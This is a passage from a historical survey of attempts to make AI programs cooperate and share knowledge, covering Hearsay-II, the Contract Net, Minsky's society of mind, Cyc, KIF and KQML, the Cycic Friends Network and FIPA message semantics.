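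Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, Hearsay-II, gave three reasons for Harpy's accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep more alternatives open, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. It had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, though they considered this an accident of the projects' histories because Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. And its builders had tested and tuned it more, which was partly a result of its design, because Harpy's speed made each test quicker.

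The comparison suggests that when the builders know the whole task in advance, it can be better to combine the pieces of knowledge once, ahead of time, than to have programs combine them again for every sentence. It doesn't show that specialised knowledge was a mistake. People had written Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and word-boundary rules separately, and the compiler joined them. Hearsay-II rated words with a procedure that was in effect a small Harpy for each word. Its builders had tried making the knowledge sources use the blackboard for their internal steps as well, but these attempts either failed or slowed the system intolerably. Both systems mixed specialisation with integration, and differed mostly in how much they integrated and when.

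Neither system was general. Harpy could recognise only sentences that its network contained, and developers had to find a way to express any new kind of knowledge as part of that network. Erman and colleagues expected this to become a serious obstacle on more complex tasks, where a blackboard would be more useful. In speech recognition, at least, later developers mostly stayed with integrated networks and used recordings to set their numerical parameters.

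### The Contract Net

Hearsay-II's knowledge sources shared one memory and one scheduler. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a way for programs on separate computers to divide up work without a shared memory or scheduler. A computer with a task to assign acts as the task's manager, and other computers bid to be the contractor. The roles are temporary, and the same computer can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another.

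Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers, or nodes, have sensors but little processing power, while others have plenty of processing power but no sensors. Node 25 needs sensor data but has no sensors, so it broadcasts an announcement. The announcement gives the type of task, node 25's position and a deadline. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, and each must provide its position and the name and type of every sensor it has.

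Node 42 has sensors and is in the right area. It ranks the announcements by their managers' distance, because a nearby manager is easier to communicate with, and waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline in case a closer manager appears. Then it sends node 25 a bid listing its position and its three sensors: two of one type (S1 and S2) and one of another (T1). Node 25 compares the bids and picks a group of nodes that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. In its award to node 42, it requests data from S1 and S2 only.

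The contractor and manager have therefore chosen each other, the contractor by distance and the manager by coverage. A contractor can also divide its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself. If no node bids, the manager can request an immediate reply from nodes that are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. It can then decide whether to wait or relax its conditions.

This does more than the blackboard to solve the problem of finding the right program, because a manager can describe what it needs without knowing which program has it. It only partly solves the problem of shared meaning. Smith supplied a simple language for describing objects and their attributes, with a few general terms such as "task" and "type". The user had to add terms such as "sensor" and decide what they covered, which Smith admitted was difficult. Researchers in the 1990s tried to standardise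 more of this with a language called KQML.

The person who programs the manager has to decide how to divide the task. Smith thought the method best suited to problems that split into fairly independent parts. Bidding determines who gets a contract, but the protocol has no general rule for choosing between two contractors' contradictory results. Smith tested the scheme only in simulations, so he couldn't show how well it would work among programs written by different organisations.

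A node that lacks a procedure required for a task can sometimes bid anyway and ask the manager to send the procedure with the award. The node's own set of tasks, Sᵢ, then grows. But a person wrote the procedure, and it already existed elsewhere in the network, so copying it makes the network more flexible without giving it an ability that no node had before.

### Minsky's society of mind

In the prologue to his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, proposed that the human mind consists of many small, cooperating processes, which he called agents. Each agent does something that requires no thought, but he argued that joining them "in certain very special ways" produces intelligence.

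The theory grew out of a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. It used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they found that no single method was enough even for this. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from vision alone, and also needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to encounter. Newell, who co-developed GPS, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes. Minsky and Papert came to think that the number of tasks involved in something as ordinary as picking up a block would overwhelm such a problem solver.

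Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it can only turn on other agents. It turns on Add, which puts one more block on the tower. Add relies on Find to locate a block, on Get to pick it up and on another agent to put it in place. Get relies on Grasp and Move. From outside, Builder would seem to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky called Builder an "agency" when considering what the whole group accomplishes, and an "agent" when considering the part by itself. The knowledge of how to build is in the connections between the agents, rather than in Find or Get.

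The danger with such an explanation is that one of the parts may turn out to be intelligent. Find, for instance, must not choose a block that is already holding up the tower, so it has to interpret the scene in light of what Builder is doing. Minsky compared a theory containing a clever agent to the chess-playing "machine" that had a person hidden inside. His rule was that theorists must replace any agent that has to do something complicated with a society of simpler agents, and repeat this until no intelligent agent is left. The rule is sound, but applying it to Find means explaining how a group of switches could relate a scene to a goal. Minsky acknowledged that this would require theories of what understanding and goals are.

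Minsky thought most agents were too simple to understand one another's languages, so he proposed that they communicate indirectly. One mechanism, the K-line, records which agents were active when the mind solved a problem and reactivates them when a similar problem comes up, which is also a way of finding the right agents. Another mechanism sends one signal to several agencies, and each responds in its own terms. The signal for an apple might produce red in the agency for colour and round in the agency for shape. The agencies don't need a common definition of "apple", because each has learned what to do when the signal arrives. Minsky used the agents Builder and Add to illustrate how a task gets divided. To handle conflicts, he proposed agents that act as critics and censors and suppress the activity of others.

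In principle, the theory addresses all four needs, but Singh observes that few people have tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments and at many levels of detail. The lack of implementation is a serious weakness because the theory depends heavily on its "very special ways" of joining agents, and without a working system it's hard to tell whether they would be enough.

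Minsky had replied to this kind of complaint before the book came out, in a paper that Singh quotes. He argued that the overall organisation of the mind raises real questions that aren't just details of implementation, and that a detailed theory misses the point if machines built on it can't think. He wrote that there was then a shortage of good ideas about the brain, and he offered his own to encourage others. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a speculative theory, but it gives little reason to believe the theory and no way to test it.

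Minsky's agents develop inside one mind, with new skills forming in layers on top of those acquired in infancy. Singh describes each society of agents as the product of genetic evolution, human culture and years of personal experience. He warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised. Minsky did not claim that connecting separately built products would produce a mind. His agents can do without a common language only because they have adapted to one another. In this respect they are more like the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which developers train together inside one network, than like expert systems from different companies.

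## The forecast that expert systems would pool their knowledge, 1985–1995

Minsky's agents could do without a common language because they had developed together inside one mind, but expert systems had no such shared past. By the mid-1980s separate teams were building them for jobs as different as diagnosing machinery and planning experiments in molecular biology, and a rule written for one system was usually no use to another. Some researchers still expected expert systems to pool their knowledge eventually. Mark Stefik at Xerox made one version of this forecast, and Lenat and Feigenbaum made another. All three also explained why simply connecting the programs would fail.

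### Stefik's market in knowledge

*The Next Knowledge Medium* (Stefik, 1986) starts from the cost of building expert systems. Builders had to collect and encode all of a system's knowledge from scratch, whereas aircraft manufacturers buy tyres and batteries from specialised companies that can make them more cheaply. Stefik wanted the builders of expert systems to get knowledge in the same way, from a market in which some people would produce knowledge bases and others would distribute, certify, translate or combine them.

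Stefik's model was rural France in the late nineteenth century, as the historian Eugen Weber had described it. He compared the expert systems of his day to the French villages before roads connected them. Until the 1860s the highways led to and from Paris and served mainly troops and tax collectors. Everyone else used tracks, which people classified in winter by how far a horse would sink into them. A peasant who carried goods to a distant town had nowhere to store them and had to take whatever the buyers offered, so most regions supplied themselves. A law of 1881 promoted rural roads, which linked the villages to the railways. In the Corrèze, where transport made fertiliser available, crop production rose 65-fold between 1866 and 1906. Ideas travelled along the same roads, and within about forty years people whose dialects had diverged shared a language.

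Roads helped French farmers because a farmer could work out what to do with a sack of fertiliser, but an expert system that receives a new fact may have no way to use it. Stefik was well aware of this problem and illustrated it with the word "water". A knowledge base for chemistry would specify when water freezes and boils and what dissolves in it. One for cooking would cover how to measure it and which utensils to use, and one for desert survival would connect it with sweat and travelling by night.

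Suppose someone merges the three and asks how much water to take on a desert trip that includes cooking rice. The merged program contains more facts about water than any of the originals, but it can't calculate the total because none of the three teams had a reason to record that water poured into the pot is no longer in the drinking bottle.

Stefik thought the market would need standard terms, much as railways needed a standard gauge. He also warned that standardisation alone would defeat the enterprise, because pieces of knowledge add up only when something intelligent enough integrates them. AI researchers had already met this problem with theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions from a list of stated facts. Much of their appeal was the idea that people could keep adding facts and the program would work out the consequences. In practice the programs had far less to work with than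 a young child. Someone who reads a book connects it with what they already know, rather than just adding the text to the end of a file.

People would have to do the integrating for the time being. Stefik's best example of a working "knowledge medium" was Trillium, a tool that Xerox's designers used to describe photocopier control panels in terms of buttons, lights and actions. Several design teams adopted it and began to exchange and combine their designs, and Xerox used it for most of its next generation of major copiers. Trillium didn't begin as an expert system, and its main benefit was giving the designers a precise language.

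Stefik offered the knowledge medium as an alternative goal for AI researchers and funders. People would remain its main source of knowledge, and it wouldn't have to wait for breakthroughs in AI. He wrote that the usual goal of AI, to build autonomous thinking machines, led in "a different, possibly contrary, direction", though he also called his own goal complementary to it. His forecast is a version of the composition claim in which people are part of the network. It doesn't support the emergence claim, because he wasn't predicting that a thinking machine would emerge from the market.

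He set no date for any of this, but he suggested that the success of Lenat's Cyc project, then two years old, would depend on whether adding knowledge became easier as the knowledge base grew.

### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, were much more ambitious. They started from the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to a task. The knowledge had to be specific because, they thought, only a small part of what experts know could be generalised across fields without losing most of its power. This view is close to Newell's trade-off between power and generality.

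Part of their evidence was that DENDRAL had found the structure of a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. The table shows how many candidate structures remained as the program used more knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
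| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

First principles eliminated only about a sixth of the candidates they were applied to. Rules for reading the output of one type of instrument eliminated all but one of the rest. A blind search would have needed a computer about 43 million times faster to get the same benefit.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also described how performance should improve as a program gains knowledge. Below the well-formedness threshold, the program has too little knowledge to state the problem. Above it, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program reaches the competence threshold and performs as well as a typical practitioner. After that, new rules mostly cover rare cases. At the total expert threshold, the program can handle nearly all of those cases, and more knowledge of the field adds very little. They estimated that 50 to 1,000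 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that the same number again would take a program much of the way to the total expert threshold. This explains how so many companies could build a useful expert system fairly quickly.

It also explains why the results were brittle, since nobody had a commercial reason to add anything from outside the field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease diagnosis program that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that the car has measles. People also perform worse outside what they know, but the decline is more gradual. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then what she knows about the manufacturer's other products, then an analogy with leaks in water pipes. If those fail, she can switch the circuit off and on again.

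They derived the breadth hypothesis from examples like this one. In unexpected situations, they proposed, intelligent behaviour often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant field. They considered the evidence strong, but not strong enough to call the hypothesis a principle.

### Why connecting expert systems would fail

The rules inside a single expert system reinforce one another, and blackboard systems such as Hearsay-II had shown that larger packets of knowledge could too. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the obvious next step, connecting hundreds of complete expert systems for an even larger benefit, was a dream that "fails to materialize."

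The reason was the simplifications that made each system efficient. They gave the example of a program that schedules jobs on factory machines. Its builders would have asked the experts how they avoid thinking about time, space and materials in general, and then written down only the details that scheduling requires. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine can still be used for large parts but small ones might fall through. The program represents machines and jobs but not base plates or holes, so it couldn't adjust the schedule even if a maintenance program sent it an accurate report of the damage.

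The "glue" between two such programs has to contain whatever both sets of builders left out. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that connecting many different expert systems would take nearly all of what they called consensus reality, the facts and rules of thumb that everyone has and assumes everyone else has. So these two, among the most prominent advocates of expert systems, rejected the idea that breadth would emerge from connecting them. They forecast instead that narrow systems would work well together once they had a broad system underneath.

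### Cyc as common ground

Cyc was meant to be that broad system. Lenat's team at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, worked through encyclopedia articles a sentence at a time. They encoded what the writer had assumed readers already knew, which they considered more important than the facts in the article. Lenat's examples in *CYC* (1995) include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

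An article on metalworking might say that a foundry uses up coke to turn ore into metal. The writer takes for granted that the coke and the ore are each worth less than the metal, since otherwise nobody would make it. The team would enter this assumption and then generalise it as far as they could, here to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

Suppose a steelworks has a program that plans production and another, from a different supplier, that checks prices. The planning program records that the furnace consumes "charge 7" and produces "grade B plate". The pricing program has prices for two catalogue numbers but no information about furnaces. If someone has linked the labels in both programs to Cyc's concepts of ore and steel, Cyc can combine the process with the prices and apply the rule. It can then flag a price list in which the ore costs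 more than the steel made from it as a probable mistake, though companies do sometimes sell at a loss. Cyc can do this without either supplier writing a rule about the other's program.

A common base also reduces the number of translators needed. If 100 programs translate one another's messages directly, they need a translator for each direction between each pair, or 100 × 99 = 9,900. If each program translates only to and from Cyc, they need 200.

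Cyc mainly addressed the need for shared meaning. To handle conflicts, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed settling for local consistency. They pointed out that physicists had worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light, and suggested that a program that ran into a contradiction should back up a little and carry on, as it would from any dead end. They had less to offer on how to find the relevant knowledge among a million entries. They planned to let Cyc find distant analogies through large, slow searches, and then study how people avoid searching so much. They argued that knowing how to choose between strategies was just another kind of knowledge that someone could write down.

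### The timetable

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that people know about a million things, counted in frames. A frame is a record of one concept, with slots for its properties. They reached this number in three ways. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles with 30 frames each gives 900,000. A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Minsky suggested that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over 200,000 hours. These are counts of different things, so their rough agreement may be a coincidence. Estimates from the number of connections in the brain were far higher, but Lenat and Feigenbaum set those aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

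They thought a useful system would need only 20 to 50 per cent of the million. Their plan for the next three decades started with writing knowledge by hand, moved on to learning from text and conversation, and ended with the program doing its own research.

| Forecast in 1987 | Implied date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A broad knowledge base of under a million frames, written by hand for about $50 million and 200 person-years | About 1997 | About 100,000 concepts and a million axioms by 1995, after 100 person-years; hand entry continued |
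| Learning mainly through language, ending with human-level breadth and depth | About 2007 | Not achieved |
| Discoveries beyond existing human knowledge | About 2017 | Not achieved |

The 1995 figures, from *CYC*, are hard to compare with the forecast because the unit changed. If a frame corresponds to a concept, the team had produced a tenth of the million with half the planned labour. If a frame corresponds to an axiom (a single statement about a concept), the team had already produced the full million with half the planned labour, but the promised learning hadn't followed.

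The dates in the 1987 paper don't quite fit together either. Lenat and Feigenbaum write in one place that the programme will take three decades, and in another that there is "suggestive evidence" that it could be complete within the century, which left thirteen years. They do, however, list their beliefs in order of confidence and put this one last.

They also predicted a "second era" of knowledge systems, in which people and computer agents would work as colleagues, each doing what they did best. Intelligence would emerge from the collaboration, and it would hardly matter whether an idea had come from the person or the machine. They gave no date for this second era. The prediction is the closest they came to an emergence claim, and the network they had in mind, like Stefik's, included people.

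### Architecture or shared knowledge

Seven years later, the problem Cyc was meant to solve remained. In *Enabling Agents to Work Together*, Guha and Lenat (1994) observed that developers had built tens of thousands of successful knowledge-based systems over twenty years, but that these systems still couldn't pool their knowledge.

Guha and Lenat contrasted two explanations for the competence of a system made of many agents. Some researchers attributed it to the architecture, arguing that many fairly simple agents become capable because somebody has organised them cleverly. Guha and Lenat's leading example of this approach was Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell had helped to design. They themselves attributed competence to the amount of useful knowledge in the whole system, most of it common sense. In their view, the architecture hardly mattered, and dividing a program into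 agents only made it easier for the builders to think about their work.

Hearsay-II made many more mistakes without its scheduler's priorities, which is some evidence that Guha and Lenat went too far. Organisation mattered there, at least for one narrow task in which the builders had already settled what every message meant. Programs from different suppliers don't start with that advantage. No scheduler could have supplied the concepts that MYCIN lacked, so they seem to have been right about which problem came first for the kind of network in the forecast.

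They compared the necessary shared knowledge to what a high-school teacher assumes pupils know on the first day of class. This includes ordinary ideas about time, space, cause and human motives, and enough history and current affairs to follow an allusion. They stressed that the teacher and pupils share most of the vocabulary and most of the knowledge that goes with it. A pupil who recognises the word "drought" but doesn't know that crops need water will learn little from a lesson on famine. Agreeing on terms therefore achieves much less than it seems to. Cooperation did work on a small scale between systems that shared a large core of knowledge. Mayfield, Finin and colleagues (1995) got two Cyc systems to solve problems together that neither could solve alone.

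### Objections from McCarthy and Smith

McCarthy read a draft of the 1987 paper and wrote to Lenat and Feigenbaum that June. He expected the paper to be a substantial contribution, and he had made a similar case in his article on expert systems and common sense. But he asked what would happen to existing programs. He wanted to know whether someone could add knowledge of events and organisms to MYCIN by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it around a new ontology. If it needed rewriting, he asked whether newer systems would too, and whether everybody would be rewriting everything every five years. He guessed that a new foundation was necessary but that MYCIN's rules could move to it more or less intact.

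McCarthy's other main objection concerned questions that involve two subjects nobody has connected. He imagined a system with one frame for horses and another for children's birthday parties. Someone proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides. The system would have to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch while each child has a turn, and what to do about any who are frightened. The answers depend on both frames and several more, and McCarthy thought that combining them required logic or something equivalent, because filling in slots one concept at a time would not be enough.

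The published paper has only a partial answer. When something was awkward to represent, Lenat's team would add a new kind of slot, and they would discover what else was missing as they went. Later events supported McCarthy's view. Around 1990, after about six years, the team had to give Cyc a new foundation. They moved it from frames to a language based on formal logic and re-entered much of what they had already written.

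A longer version of the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, along with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, a critique by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith thought that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about intelligence to a detailed building plan, leaving out the theory that should connect them. In his view, for instance, they had no real account of what makes an entry in a knowledge base mean anything. They treated meaning as something an entry has by itself, whereas Smith thought it also depends on the circumstances and on what the system does with the entry. For example, "the pass is closed today" is true or false depending on when and where someone says it.

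Lenat and Feigenbaum had already argued in 1987 that researchers who turn to mathematics too early miss unexpected results, and that the best way to study intelligence was to write large programs and see what went wrong. They planned to describe seeing and moving in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who do those things, without giving it senses or a body.

Cyc's developers later dealt with part of the problem of context by placing each assertion in a context where it holds, so that "Ronald Reagan is president" can be true for 1985 and false for 1995. This works for the circumstances somebody has thought to specify. It does little to answer Smith's deeper question of what connects the entry to Reagan.

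### What became of Cyc

Lenat continued the work at a new company, Cycorp, and kept setting target dates. In 2001 he expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at about 30 million, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is four times the money and ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed for the stage in which people would write the assertions by hand.

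These figures also allow a rough version of Stefik's test. The team produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and averaged 15,000 over the whole life of the project. If adding knowledge had become much easier as Cyc grew, the difference should be far larger. The comparison is crude because the later person-years include work for customers and the assertions vary in difficulty. Costs per assertion fell sharply after about 2015, but that may be because much of the new material was specialised and easier to formalise than common sense.

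US government agencies paid for several projects that used Cyc, including a database of terrorist groups and attacks that analysts could query. By 2016 Lenat considered Cyc essentially complete, and a company called Lucid was selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid's work with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, on finding patients for clinical studies. Lucid had to add new medical knowledge for this work. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation to drain fluid from around the heart, and the system was supposed to list the right people and explain each choice.

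Lenat later claimed that about 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base before the project started. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence that a common base can support specialised work as he had predicted. But the figure is his own, and Cycorp published so little that outsiders couldn't check it or tell whether a simpler database would have done as well. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc was generally intelligent, and thinks that the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about the system's quality, but it doesn't explain why Cyc never began to learn by itself. If it had, that would have been hard to miss, and Cycorp would have had a strong interest in announcing it.

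Lenat and Feigenbaum bet that broad competence requires an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and that people would have to write the first large instalment by hand. In Wolfram (2023), *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram, who develops mathematical software, still agreed wholeheartedly with the first bet. Cyc's history counts mostly against the second. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's wishful thoughts, and they expected writing by hand to be the fastest method only until a program could read. In 2023 Cycorp's staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it to Cyc.

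## The attempt to give programs a common language, 1990–2010

Cyc's builders wanted specialised programs to share one enormous knowledge base. Around 1990, DARPA launched a less demanding plan called the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which three other American organisations also sponsored. Developers would keep their own knowledge bases, and researchers would standardise only what passed between those knowledge bases.

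In *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) complained, like Stefik, that developers had to build nearly every knowledge base from scratch, even in fields such as medicine where other teams had already encoded much of the same material. Their plan was for developers to work more like house builders, who can buy bricks, timber or a whole prefabricated wall. A developer would take an ontology (an explicit list of concepts and relations) and some reasoning programs from a library, write whatever was new, and perhaps submit the new parts to the library, where "knowledge librarians" would check them.

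Cyc could be one large item in this library, but nobody would have to use it. Groups of specialists could write small ontologies for their own subjects, and these might eventually merge into something as broad as Cyc.

Neches and colleagues hoped the library would help people build systems too big for one person to build, in areas such as engineering design and logistics. They didn't predict that general intelligence would emerge from it. But they thought single, self-contained intelligent systems were becoming inadequate for complex tasks, so their plan relied on the composition claim, with people choosing most of the combinations.

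### Four obstacles

Neches and colleagues identified four obstacles to sharing, and the effort set up a working group for each.

| Obstacle | Example | Working group's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Different ways of representing knowledge | One system stores rules and another stores frames | A common exchange format, KIF, with translators into and out of it |
| Dialects of the same representation language | Descendants of a language called KL-One differ in notation and in small points of meaning | One common specification for each family of languages |
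| No conventions for asking and answering | A program can query a database in a standard language but can't query an expert system | A message language, KQML |
| Different concepts | One knowledge base divides objects into physical and abstract; another divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things | Shared ontologies |

They thought the first obstacle was permanent, because no single way of representing knowledge suits every program. For example, two existing programs, COMET and DRAMA, could both have used the same description of an electromechanical device. COMET produced maintenance instructions and mainly had to look facts up quickly. DRAMA worked out how design changes would affect logistics, so it had to draw conclusions quickly from large amounts of changing information. A format that suited one might have slowed the other.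 The working group therefore intended KIF only for exchange, and each program would keep its own internal format.

The second obstacle was that a common notation doesn't guarantee that two programs will draw the same conclusions from the same facts. If a language is expressive enough to be useful, a practical program that reasons in it will miss some consequences, and two programs may miss different ones. The working group planned a small core language in which programs had to find all the consequences, and a larger language in which they had to find at least a specified set.

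The fourth obstacle was probably the hardest. Researchers at Stanford had found that several of their collaborators' programs described machines in terms of modules, ports and connections, under slightly different names. Reconciling such programs is mostly a matter of agreeing on one set of names. The table's two ways of dividing objects are much harder to reconcile. A business plan is abstract and a chair is physical, but both can be broken into parts, so the categories in one scheme cut across those in the other. Neches and colleagues admitted that there was no consensus yet on what shared ontologies should contain or what form they should take.

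### One request, layer by layer

The florist's route program needs to know how much snow will be on the pass. Without any conventions, the weather program might reply "snow: 3", which could mean several things. Using the effort's layers, the route program might send this request instead:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      route-planner
  :receiver    weather-office
  :reply-with  question-7
  :language    KIF
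  :ontology    mountain-roads
  :content     (snow-depth pass-summit tuesday ?cm))
```

The last line is the content, written in KIF, the Knowledge Interchange Format. The question mark shows which value the sender wants. KIF is a form of predicate logic, a notation for statements about things and the relations between them, with additions for purposes such as defining new terms and stating rules that have exceptions. Genesereth and Fikes (1992) wrote its manual, *Knowledge Interchange Format*, with eleven collaborators, including McCarthy.

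KIF determines how to write the statement, but the definition of "snow-depth" comes from the ontology, here an imaginary one called "mountain-roads". It might specify that "snow-depth" relates a place, a day and a number, and that the number is the depth of snow on the road surface, in centimetres, at six in the morning.

Everything else belongs to KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which had about two dozen standard message types. "Ask-one" requests a single answer. The weather program would reply with a "tell" message that repeats the content, with 3 in place of the question mark, and gives "question-7" as the request it answers. If the route program wrapped its question in a "subscribe" message, it would receive a new answer whenever the forecast changed. The weather program could also send an "advertise" message to announce which questions it accepts. An intermediary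 called a broker could then forward requests to it, so the route program wouldn't need any information about the weather program.

KQML doesn't interpret a message's content, so a broker can deliver the message using only its outer labels, and programmers can write the content in any language. But this also means that KQML can't detect a misunderstanding. If the weather program measures snow in inches and still labels its answers "mountain-roads", every message will arrive intact, but the receiving program may misread the depth and the van may get stuck.

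The layers address finding the right program and sharing meanings, two of the four things a network needs. Someone still has to program the route planner to split up the florist's question. The layers also include no way to choose between two weather programs that disagree. Neches and colleagues listed contradictions within large knowledge bases as a problem for later research.

### Fewer translators

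Like Cyc, a common format was expected to reduce the number of translators needed. Twenty systems would need 20 × 19 = 380 translators if each pair translated directly, but only 2 × 20 = 40 if they all went through KIF. Adding a twenty-first system would require 40 more translators with direct translation, but only two more with KIF.

In 1994, a team at MCC put the idea of a common language into practice, using Cyc as the intermediary between programs. *Global Information Management via Local Autonomous Agents*, by Huhns, Singh and Ksiezyk, describes a prototype for telecommunications companies. These companies took more than two weeks to provide a customer with one type of digital line, because the job required 48 operations on 16 different database systems, and people did 23 of them by hand.

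The prototype consisted of four expert systems, which took orders, scheduled the work, carried it out on the databases, and suggested repairs when something failed. The scheduling system used the term "Transaction" and the repair system used "DBTransaction". The team linked both terms to Cyc's "DatabaseTransaction", so the two systems could exchange messages about the same thing without changing their own vocabulary. The team aimed to cut the two weeks to less than two hours but didn't report whether they succeeded.

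To make the links, a software tool compared names and suggested matches, and a person chose between them. If Cyc had no suitable concept, someone had to add one. The links covered only the terms each system used to describe its subject, not the procedures it followed. The calculation above counts translators without measuring how hard each one is to write, so it probably overstates the saving.

Another trial, *PACT* (Cutkosky, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993), connected four engineering systems that were already in use separately, each modelling different aspects of a small robotic manipulator. This is better evidence for composition than a demonstration with programs written for the occasion. But the researchers, from Stanford and three companies, were working together on the experiment, so they could settle any differences of meaning among themselves.

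### The Cycic Friends Network

Mayfield and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that two knowledge bases could reason together. Their Cycic Friends Network (1995) ran two copies of Cyc on separate machines. Both copies had Cyc's common core, which the researchers put at about 500,000 assertions (half the figure Lenat gave the same year). Both also had terms for geography and politics, such as "borders on" and "head of state". The researchers then gave each copy some knowledge that the other lacked.

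| | Geo | Pol |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which countries border each other; which regions, continents and hemispheres they are in | Types of government, military strength and heads of state of several countries |
| Rules | If A is part of B, and B is north of C, then A is north of C (and likewise for other directions) | A country with an authoritarian government and a strong military is likely to attack a neighbour with a weak military; the head of state of a democratic country is an elected leader |

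One test question asked which Middle Eastern countries were likely to attack another country. Cyc answers questions by searching for a proof, and at each point in the search it keeps a record of what it still has to prove. The team added a module that could send this record to the other copy. Suppose the question goes to Pol:

1. Pol finds its rule about likely attacks. It now needs a country with an authoritarian government and a strong military that borders a country with a weak one.
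2. Its own facts supply Iraq as the possible attacker and Kuwait as the possible victim, but it has no information about borders.
3. It sends the unfinished proof to Geo, which takes it one step further, using the fact that Iraq borders Kuwait, and returns the result.
4. Pol gets the last missing fact, that Iraq is in the Middle East, in the same way. It answers that Iraq is likely to attack Kuwait.

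The copy that received the question stayed in charge. The other copy couldn't send the proof on again, since the two might then have passed it back and forth forever. The two copies exchanged messages in KQML, with Cyc's own logical language instead of KIF.

The second question asked for elected heads of state of countries north of the equator, and the network answered "John Major". This required a rule from each copy. Pol used its rule to infer that Major was an elected leader, and Geo applied its rule twice, first to infer that Europe was north of the equator and then that Great Britain was.

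This example confuses the head of state with the head of government. In 1995 Britain's head of state was the Queen, and Major was the head of government. The formal version of the question asks for heads of government, so the error may be only in the English description. But if Pol contained the rule as described, along with the correct head of state, it would have inferred that somebody had elected the Queen. Consulting Geo wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since Geo contained no facts about governments.

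Neither copy could answer either question alone, so the network supports the composition claim on a small scale. But the conditions were very favourable. The copies shared a reasoning program, a vocabulary and half a million assertions, and the researchers had limited the overlap in the rest of their knowledge to make contradictions unlikely. The researchers also acknowledged that a single Cyc containing all the knowledge could easily have answered both questions, so splitting it up was useful as a test but gave the system no new ability.

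Nothing in the demonstration failed outright, but Mayfield and colleagues described several problems that would matter in a larger network. Sending messages over the internet takes much longer than reasoning on one machine, so a program has to be selective about when it queries another. They were trying a method in which a copy first searched all its own information and, if that failed, used the failed search to choose what to send. They had also tried giving each copy advance information about which subjects the other covered, which worked well for a few closely linked systems.

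Finding the right program was difficult too. The network matched requests to programs one relation at a time, which would be too detailed for a large number of programs. The network's designers wanted each program to summarize its own knowledge automatically, since writing summaries by hand would take too long. They handled contradictions by assuming that any program listed as an expert on a subject was correct about it.

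### FIPA and the problem of belief

KQML had no official body to maintain its definition, and projects developed their own dialects. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to provide a standard. Early members included British Telecom, France Telecom, Siemens and NEC.

FIPA's message language had nearly the same basic design as KQML and used the same notation, as Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) explained in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*. FIPA also standardised some whole conversations, including several kinds of auction and a version of Smith's Contract Net.

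The main difference was in how FIPA defined its messages. A program s can properly "inform" another program r that a statement φ is true only if

Bₛφ ∧ ¬Bₛ(Bifᵣφ ∨ Uifᵣφ)

B stands for belief. Bifᵣφ means that r has a definite belief about φ, for or against, and Uifᵣφ means that r leans one way without being sure. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view about it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ.

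This definition is precise but very hard to enforce. Suppose the weather program informs the route program that the pass will be clear, but the van gets stuck in snow. Whether the weather program broke the rule depends on whether it believed its forecast. The florist can't inspect the program to check this, and even its programmer might struggle to identify anything in the code that counts as a belief.

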